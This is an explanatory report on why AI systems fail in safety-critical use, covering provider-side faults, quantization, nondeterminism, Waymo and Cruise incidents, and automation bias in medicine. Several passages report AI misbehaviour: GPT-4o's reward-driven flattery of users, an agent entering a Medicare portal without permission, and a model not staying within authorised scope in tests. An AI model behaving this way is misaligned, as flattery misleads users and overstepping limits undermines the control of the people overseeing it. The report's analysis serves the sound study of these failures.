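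InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit of 6,852 session files by one user, Stella Laurenzo. She found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it towards editing it straight away. That fits Anthropic's explanation, although the company hasn't verified all of her claims. Another user said the length limits stayed in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal, which would be more serious if true. A third pointed out that people working with the model directly notice worse answers, but in an automated process nobody may notice until several steps later. This applies well beyond programming.

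Neither of Anthropic's reports concerned a safety-critical deployment. They show that faults like these occur, can get past a well-resourced developer's tests and can last for weeks, but not how often such faults reach hospitals or injure anyone. A doctor also can't safely test a dose by trying it, as a programmer can with code. Anthropic chose to publish these reports, so the lack of similar ones from other developers doesn't mean their systems are more reliable.

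The faults of 2026 would not have affected medical software that used Claude through the API. But the supplier of such software writes the system prompts, chooses the defaults and may manage the conversation history, so it could make the same kinds of mistake.

### Storing the weights at lower precision

Providers can save money by rounding a model's weights, which is known as quantization. Rounding from 16 bits to eight reduces the size of a model with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to 70. An eight-bit weight can take at most 256 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight, so the rounded model differs slightly from the one its developer tested.

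*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 commercial services running gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Thirteen used 16-bit weights, and six used an eight-bit format. On average, the eight-bit services scored 5.5 points lower on one set of mathematics problems and 9 points lower on AIME 2025, a harder set from a competition. Quick tests in the style of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, showed no difference.

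The services may differ in more than the precision of their weights, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The preprint also gives the spread of AIME scores across the services as 12.5 points in some places in its text but 9.5 in its table. The exact losses are therefore uncertain, but long calculations would plausibly lose more accuracy than short answers. If rounding causes a serious mistake once in every 100,000 tokens, an answer of ten tokens has a 0.01% chance of containing one, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has a 9.5% chance.

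Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tests for this problem. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), the company recommends a mathematics test with long answers because it reveals quantization damage and cache bugs that short tests miss. A hospital supplier that checked a quantized model only on multiple-choice medical questions might not notice that the model's long summaries had become worse.

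### Different answers at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the same question should always get the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this by sending a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

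Because computers round numbers, the total they get can depend on the order in which they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

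Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that when a typical language model generates text, the order of the additions depends on the size of the batch, because the software divides the work differently for large and small batches. It found that the variation doesn't come from chips finishing parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the answer about one patient can depend on how busy the system is. Caching can also change the order of the additions if the software handles stored text separately from new text.

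The lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change made the system slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the best version of the new software took 42.

These tiny differences matter only when the model is nearly undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A dose with a probability of 99% is therefore fairly unlikely to change from one request to the next, but a triage answer could change if "emergency department now" has a probability of 51% and "see a doctor tomorrow" has 49%.

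A small early difference can also grow, because each new token depends on all the previous ones. *M-GATE* (2026) cites research in which accuracy varied by a few points between repeated runs at the same settings, most of all for models that write long chains of reasoning. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models were highly unreliable in longer conversations at temperature zero, and attributed this to small differences that compound over tokens and turns.

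Perfectly repeatable answers can still be wrong, and they can make a model look more certain than it is. If the model gives the correct dose a probability of 55% and a dangerous one 45%, a test at temperature zero will record the correct dose every time. *GYROval* (2026) cites a related argument by the researcher Miller that lowering the temperature for a test can bias the result. A hospital that plans to run the model at temperature 1 should test it at that temperature, with several answers to each question.

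### The same model from different providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can offer the same model. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and found that every model's score varied by provider. The largest difference reported in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* was for GLM-4.6, which scored around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst.

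The gap overstates the difference in answer quality, because Epoch counted a question as failed if the provider still returned an error message after several attempts. An operator would notice an error message, but other causes would be harder to detect. Some providers cut answers off early or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. When Epoch reached Amazon's service through the intermediary OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting was lost, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same.

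Failures in tool calls are particularly relevant to medical software. A tool call is a structured request from the model to another program, for example to look up a blood test. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compared providers of the company's Kimi K2 models on 4,000 requests in November 2025. For one version, several providers formatted every tool call correctly, while the lowest-scoring provider did so 72% of the time.

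A correctly formatted call can still come at the wrong time. The provider Groq formatted all of its calls correctly, but it scored only 70% for making calls on the same occasions as Moonshot's own service. Moonshot considers scores above 80% acceptable. Moonshot sells the service used as the standard, so it has an interest in its competitors looking worse, but it has published the code and half of the test set, so others can check at least part of the result.

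vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's effort to match Moonshot's results by running the published Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, a widely used free program for serving models. On his first attempt, the model made only 218 successful tool calls, compared with over 1,200 on Moonshot's own service. He then found out why the results differed.

The main cause was a missing marker at the end of the model's input, which should have opened the assistant's turn. vLLM left it out because, as a security measure, it ignores settings that a model's formatting code doesn't explicitly list. No error message appeared, and the model often continued the user's text instead of replying to it. The software also sometimes turned an empty message into a fragment of code and inserted that into the conversation. After Moonshot corrected its formatting code, the number of successful calls rose to about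 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed, partly because the model sometimes called tools that weren't available in that request. Moonshot's own service blocks such calls, but vLLM had no equivalent safeguard.

Providers can also differ in ways unrelated to the quality of the model's answers. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that providers accept different lengths of input and handle errors differently. If a hospital switched to a provider with a lower input limit, long patient records might no longer fit.

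*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy differed between a company's API and its chatbot. The researchers repeated part of the test from three accounts with each provider to see if providers were treating some customers differently, and found no reliable differences between accounts. A hospital whose staff use the chatbot should test the chatbot, because results from the API may not apply.

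### Testing whether a service runs the right model

An operator usually can't inspect a provider's servers, but it can compare their output with output from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The operator sends the same prompts to both systems many times and checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

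The version of the test that worked best compares answers to the same prompt position by position and counts how many characters or tokens match. Answers from one system should resemble each other no more than they resemble answers from the other system. The test measures the distance between the systems as

distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the service − 2 × similarity between them

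where each similarity is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose two reference answers match at 30% of positions on average, two answers from the service match at 34%, and one of each matches at 29%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 0.58 = 0.06. To find out if this could be chance, a computer mixes all the answers together, divides them randomly into two groups and calculates the distance again. If only four of 1,000 random divisions give a distance of 0.06 or more, the two systems probably differ.

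In simulations with an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected changes such as quantization about three times in four (median power 77.4%). Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them, with each audit costing less than a dollar. Those results are too old to be a reliable guide to the same companies today, but the method still works for any model with published weights.

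The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It also detected quantization less often when it compared characters instead of tokens, which is often necessary because many services return only finished text. Some differences between models don't change how often characters match, so this version of the test can't detect them. Coding and instruction tasks exposed more deviations than continuing Wikipedia articles did, so a hospital should use prompts that resemble its own work.

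An operator that finds a difference between two systems still has to check whether the answers have become less accurate. On a coding test, the distance between two systems explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

A sample of 250 answers can also miss rare faults. A routing error that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about two of the answers and hardly change the averages. If routing is sticky, all 250 requests might go to healthy servers.

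Other methods can get more information from each answer but need more access. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that uses a trusted copy's probabilities to rank each answer from a service against about 100 answers from the copy. If the two systems match, every rank should be equally common. DiFR's own method relies on both systems using the same random seed, the number that determines the random draws, so that their answers should be nearly identical. But Epoch points out that not every provider lets customers set the seed.

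Outside customers have no trusted copy of a model such as Claude to check its answers against, because its weights are secret. A hospital can instead save answers from the week it approved the system and compare later answers with those. This can reveal a change, but if the service already had a fault that week, the hospital will be using faulty answers as its standard.

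## Systems that behave as built but not as intended

Even if the model, prompts and servers all work correctly, an intent gap can arise at four points between what a person wants and what the system does in ordinary use.

### Where intent gets lost

Suppose a carmaker wants its driverless cars never to endanger children getting on or off a school bus. The wish can fail in these ways:

| Gap | How a car could end up passing a bus | What the designer should ask |
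|---|---|---|
| From wish to written requirement | The requirement is to stop for a bus with flashing lights, with no mention of staying stopped | If the system met every requirement, would people be satisfied? |
| From requirement to training objective | Engineers reward the model for driving like people in recordings, some of whom pass buses | Would a perfect score guarantee that the system meets the requirement? |
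| From objective to learned behaviour | Nearly all the buses in the training data are yellow, so the model doesn't stop for a white one | Does the model still score well on cases unlike its training data? |
| From tested conditions to actual use | The tests took place on an empty road, but in traffic a truck hides the bus's lights | Do the tests cover the conditions the system will meet? |

The health care algorithm was meant to predict need, but its training objective was to predict costs. In much of a car's software, engineers set priorities by hand instead of training a model, and those priorities play the same role as a training objective.

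The right repair depends on where the system departed from what was intended. Retraining a model won't help if the requirement is wrong. But companies rarely publish their requirements or objectives, so outsiders see only the system's behaviour, and mistakes at different stages could produce the same behaviour.

The carmakers' standard ISO 21448 addresses the gap between tested conditions and actual use. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), under this standard designers should define the conditions in which a system may operate, detect when it has left them, and have it switch to a safe fallback.

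### Waymo and the school buses

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The taxi then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

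According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo replied that the lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's angle and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. If so, the Atlanta case may have come from a difference between tested conditions and actual use. Waymo's reply doesn't explain why the car stopped and then proceeded.

Most of the evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The district had issued Waymo 20 citations by December 1, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). By mid-January it had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. None of the cars hit anyone. In one case, a car passed the bus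 "while the student was still in the road", the district's lawyer wrote in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that children were visible in seven of the first 22 videos.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had features to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On August 20, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and deployed it widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove past the flashing lights to clear the road.

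Getting out of a bus's way and waiting for children to cross are both sensible aims. The software put the first ahead of the second, and Waymo's remedy was to stop it from doing so, which suggests a gap between the requirement and the objective. But the recall report doesn't disclose Waymo's written requirements. If they never ranked the two aims, the gap opened earlier, between the wish and the requirement. If a trained model made the new predictions and got stopped buses wrong, part of the problem lies between the objective and the learned behaviour. Wherever the problem arose, Waymo's testing before the release didn't catch it.

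The defect probably doesn't account for every incident. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations "since May 2025", a spokesperson told Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. If the first was in May, it came about three months before the faulty release. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the defect, all between September 25 and November 14, whereas Austin alone had issued 20 by the start of December, though some of those may have reached Waymo too late for its count.

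### Whether the fix worked

Waymo installed the new software between November 5 and 17, before it announced the recall. The Austin district complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo told it on November 5 that updates were in place. That complaint is a little unfair, because some cars were still waiting for the update. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists later violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, which are harder to excuse because they happened after the installation was finished.

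In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to the district's transport director. In a parking lot, testers can easily check whether a car recognises different flashing lights, but it's hard to check what the car does when other traffic starts moving around it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. For example, if there had been 40 incidents in the two months before the fix and 60 in the eight months of school after it, most would have come after the fix, but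 the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to 7.5. Even 7.5 a month would be far too many for a fault that the company said it had fixed.

Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a witness catches the violation.

### The remote assistant who answered "No"

The incident on January 12, 2026, doesn't resemble the defect in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't force companies to change anything, gives a preliminary account of the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

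Just before eight in the morning, a school bus was picking up students on a five-lane street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

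*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing traffic prompted the car to send a query. The NTSB's account gives the order of events but doesn't establish that the traffic caused the query.

The car stopped, sent a question to a person and followed the answer, which is what a cautious designer might want, up to a point. This is roughly the reverse of automation bias, because a machine acted on a human's mistake. The fix in the recall would not have helped, since nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car moved because its software had determined that it was blocking the bus.

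The question was also badly designed because it combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. If the assistant had answered separately whether there was a bus and whether its stop arms were out, the software could have compared each answer with the images from its own cameras, and a contradiction would have been a good reason to keep waiting.

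It isn't clear where this case belongs. If Waymo had no written requirement for what to do when an assistant's answer conflicts with the car's sensors, the gap is between what Waymo wanted and what it required. If it had tested remote assistance only with clear video and assistants who had time to look, the gap is between the test conditions and actual use. The NTSB's account doesn't describe what the assistant could see or how long they had to answer. In December, NHTSA had asked in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what part remote assistants played around school buses and on what grounds they could let a car proceed. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the reply was due on January 20, eight days after the incident.

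### Waymo's argument from its overall record

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m., when its buses carry students. Waymo refused and pointed to its safety record. By its own figures, its cars have one-fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians.

If these figures are right, they're a strong argument for having Waymo's cars on the road, but they're little evidence of how safely the cars behave around school buses. They average over all kinds of driving, and encounters with stopped buses are a tiny part of it. They can also reflect software that the cars no longer run. Waymo reached 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, a month before the release that made its cars pass stopped buses.

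Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that the company's cars were better than human drivers around school buses, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure.

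The two can disagree this much because the public data don't show how often vehicles meet stopped school buses. Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing buses, and Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of them. Waymo's citation rate was about ten times the average if its cars made up one in 3,000 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but about a third of the average if they made up one in 100. Waymo has said only that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week nationwide, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In its December letter, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each vehicle, which would settle this.

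An assistant police chief in Austin instead compared repeat citations. About 98% of the people cited in the first semester didn't get a second citation, whereas Waymo got 24 citations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a fleet drives far more than one person does. But all the cars run the same software, so a company should be able to correct all of them after the first few citations.

Even a good record around buses wouldn't fully answer the district's request, because Waymo could have stopped its cars for those eight hours and run them for the rest of the day. Waymo's strongest reply would be that riders would have switched to human drivers during those hours, and that the switch might have injured more people than the pause protected. That's possible, but Waymo would need figures for those hours to show it.

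On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The braking seems to have worked very well. But the comparison appears to assume that the human driver would also have started at 17 miles per hour, and a careful driver might have been going slower past a double-parked car near a school. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave in such places. If nobody had written a requirement to slow down where children might be hidden, the fault would lie in requirements that left out something people wanted the car to do.

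### Cruise's pull-over in 2023

The case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mainly by General Motors, shows how a safety measure can cause harm. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over after a crash usually reduces risk, because other vehicles can hit a car that stays in a traffic lane. Cruise had designed its cars to stay where they were after certain collisions, but this car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, for which the planned response was to pull over. A technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, included in the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report to Cruise's board (2024), found that one of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout,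 and that the software briefly detected them but did not track them as part of a person.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions. This case only partly fits "behaved as built", because the car misjudged the impact, which was an ordinary error, but then pulled over as designed. The failure fits most naturally as a gap between tested conditions and actual use, since few designers would have thought to test a crash in which another vehicle throws a person under the car. If Cruise trained its collision detector on examples, the gap could also lie between the objective and what the detector learned. The published account doesn't settle this.

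The Cruise case also shows a weakness in the advice that a system should fall back to a safe action when something goes wrong. The car selects its fallback using the same sensors and software that may have just failed. A rule such as "after hitting a person, don't move" protects the person only if the car detects that it has hit someone.

### Rewarding flattery

The clearest public example of a gap between requirement and training objective comes from a chatbot. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is the field's word for a model's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy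 or their interests.)

OpenAI improves its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, other software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These scores, or reward signals, are a proxy objective, the chatbot's equivalent of a proxy label. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

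A simple version of such a combined score is

R = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

where w is the weight on users' clicks. Suppose a user asks whether he can stop taking his blood pressure drug because he feels fine. An honest answer advises him to talk to his doctor first, and a flattering one congratulates him on listening to his body.

| Answer | Main score | Thumbs score | Total if w = 0.2 | Total if w = 0.6 |
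|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once the weight w exceeds about 0.44. When w is 0.6, switching from honesty to flattery raises a model's score from 0.60 to 0.74, so training looks successful even though the advice gets worse.

OpenAI's checks before the release had much the same weakness. The new model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but this was to be expected because it had been trained to win their approval, so the trial was hardly independent evidence.

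Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI relied on its favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

This case is easier to classify than Waymo's because OpenAI had already published a requirement that its models shouldn't be sycophantic. OpenAI's intent matched that requirement, but the reward signals pushed the model in another direction. It is less certain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed, because the update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that looked good separately may have done harm together.

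### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses a series of steps and carries them out through other software. Whoever sets it up gives it a goal and some means, such as a browser or a password, but can't list everything it mustn't do with them. An AI agent's access to a Medicare portal in 2026 illustrates the difference between being able to enter a system and having permission to be there. In a related case, OpenAI shelved the October 2026 release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Such behaviour can start between wish and requirement, if nobody wrote the limits down. It can start between requirement and training objective, if training rewarded finished tasks without penalising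 the agent for how it finished them, or between objective and learned behaviour, if the agent respected limits in training but not in new situations. The public information about these two cases isn't enough to tell which applies.

### Turning an ambiguous instruction into a safe action

An operator's instruction to a running system can be as incomplete as a written requirement, and there is less time to correct it. Suppose an ambulance dispatcher tells an AI system to "free up crews for urgent calls". The system could do this by postponing routine hospital transfers, turning back crews on their way to less urgent patients, or closing calls that have been open for hours. The dispatcher almost certainly means the first, and would not want a call closed while the patient was still waiting for an ambulance.

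The system could ask which one the dispatcher means, but asking takes time and the answer may be wrong. Let q be the chance that the system's best guess is wrong, e the chance that the person's answer is wrong, H the harm of acting on the wrong meaning, and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

(q − e) × H > c

Suppose the system's best guess is wrong 5% of the time, a wrong action delays help by 60 minutes, and asking a dispatcher takes two minutes. If the dispatcher always answers correctly, asking prevents an average of three minutes of delay, which is more than the two minutes it takes. If the dispatcher is busy and answers wrongly 3% of the time, asking prevents only 1.2 minutes of delay and is no longer worth it. When a mistake could kill someone, the two minutes matter much less than whether the dispatcher's answer is more reliable than the system's guess.

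In practice, nobody knows these numbers exactly, and a system's estimate of its own q can be badly wrong. A system that assigns 99% probability to the wrong meaning won't request clarification. Al-Refai and colleagues also point out that an agent's actions can be irreversible and small errors can build up over many steps. An operator can limit the damage by letting the system postpone a transfer on its own but requiring a person's approval before it closes a call.

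Sometimes the system can choose an action that is acceptable whatever the person meant, so the question doesn't need an answer. The Waymo car in Austin was already doing this by waiting when it sent its query about the bus. If it had kept waiting until the stop arms folded away, and the wait had proved unnecessary, the worst likely result would have been an annoyed driver behind it. Instead, the answer from Michigan led it to take a dangerous action.

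Waiting isn't always safe, however. Lung and Carlson report that when a power failure put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other vehicles. A stationary car can hold up an ambulance, and Cruise had its cars pull over after many collisions because stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous. The rule "when in doubt, stop" works beside a school bus but not at a busy junction with no working lights, so designers can use hazard analysis to work out the safest default for each situation they foresee.

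## Why human approval misses errors

Many organisations guard against AI errors by having a person approve the output. Ontario expects doctors to review the notes their AI scribes write, and Waymo's car sent a remote assistant a query about the school bus. The protection this gives depends largely on whether the person misses the same cases as the machine.

### Two checks that fail together

Suppose an AI system misses 10% of tumours on a set of scans, and a radiologist working alone also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, and either of them can call a patient back for tests, together they miss

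0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

of the tumours. But if the radiologist misses 60% of the tumours that the AI missed, they miss 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% together. Out of 1,000 tumours, the AI misses 100. An independent radiologist would find 90 of those, and this one finds 40.

A radiologist can miss the same tumour as the AI without trusting the AI too much, because a small, faint tumour is hard for both of them to see. To find out how much of the 60% comes from trust, a hospital could have radiologists read the same scans without the AI's result.

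The calculation also assumes that the radiologist never dismisses a correct alert. In practice the person usually has the final say, so a fuller formula is

joint miss rate = m × r + (1 − m) × d

where m is the share of cases the AI misses, r is the share of those that the reviewer also misses, and d is the share of correct alerts that the reviewer dismisses. With m at 10%, r at 60% and d at 5%, the joint miss rate is 10.5%, slightly worse than the radiologist alone. Automation bias raises r and alarm fatigue raises d. Time pressure and loss of skill can raise both.

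### Automation bias

Automation bias can make people act on a wrong output, or do nothing because no alert appeared. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the first of these errors. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

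| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists correctly rated only 45.5% of the images with wrong suggestions. That figure is rough because it comes from only five radiologists. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, and a real clinic would be unlikely to keep using a system that was wrong 30% of the time.

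Doctors can also miss errors in written AI advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases. Both groups could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, but the researchers had planted errors in one group's recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for the other, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). If the planted errors lowered accuracy only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large.

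All of these physicians had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. The training clearly didn't prevent every mistake, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped a little. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but that matters less than usual here because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

A more accurate model makes errors rarer, and people are bad at spotting rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A hospital that replaces its AI with a better one may therefore find that its reviewers catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. Fewer mistakes would usually still get through overall. For example, if the model's error rate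 falls from 10% to 1% while the share of those errors that reviewers miss rises from 40% to 60%, the share of all cases with an uncaught error falls from 4% to 0.6%.

### Too many alarms, too little time, too little practice

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after too many false or unimportant ones. Carelessness doesn't fully explain it, because with six false sepsis alerts for each true one, as in the Boston data, a nurse who ignores an alert is right six times out of seven. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues found that the likelihood of a primary care clinician accepting a software reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same patient encounter. Patients with many reminders may differ from other patients, so the number of reminders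 may not explain the whole drop.

Human approval misses errors partly because reviewers lack the time to check every output properly. A reviewer with 160 outputs to approve in an eight-hour shift has three minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can properly check only 48, or 30%. A faster AI that produces more outputs lowers this share unless the organisation hires more reviewers.

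It is less clear how haste affects judgement within those three minutes. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's advice (*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*). The advice improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, though it seemed to make the experts rely more on bad advice.

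Reviewers may also lose the skill their review depends on. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy, and compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

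Lost skill is a plausible explanation, since the doctors were experienced and had got used to the highlighting. But the study did not randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI, so the patients may have differed. The doctors may also have been busier, since the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including 734 with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Even with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the old rate without it. If lost skill were the only problem, the AI should have made up for much of it. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose this skill.

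### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas in high-risk images.

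In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening, and in January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the two-year follow-up in *The Lancet*. The follow-up counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening.

| Measure | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
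| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Its rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial shows that AI support was not meaningfully worse, but not whether it was better. The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret because some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping patients.

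MASAI doesn't refute the mammography experiment, because it didn't plant wrong suggestions. A radiologist in the trial may well have dismissed a tumour because the score was low, but any such harm was too small to outweigh the benefits of the AI. This result counts against the claim that automation bias makes AI support dangerous in general. It comes from one screening programme, one AI system and experienced radiologists, so it's a good argument for that arrangement and a weaker one for chatbots or sepsis alerts. The radiologists could also look at the mammogram itself and disagree with the score.

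### The strike on a school in Minab

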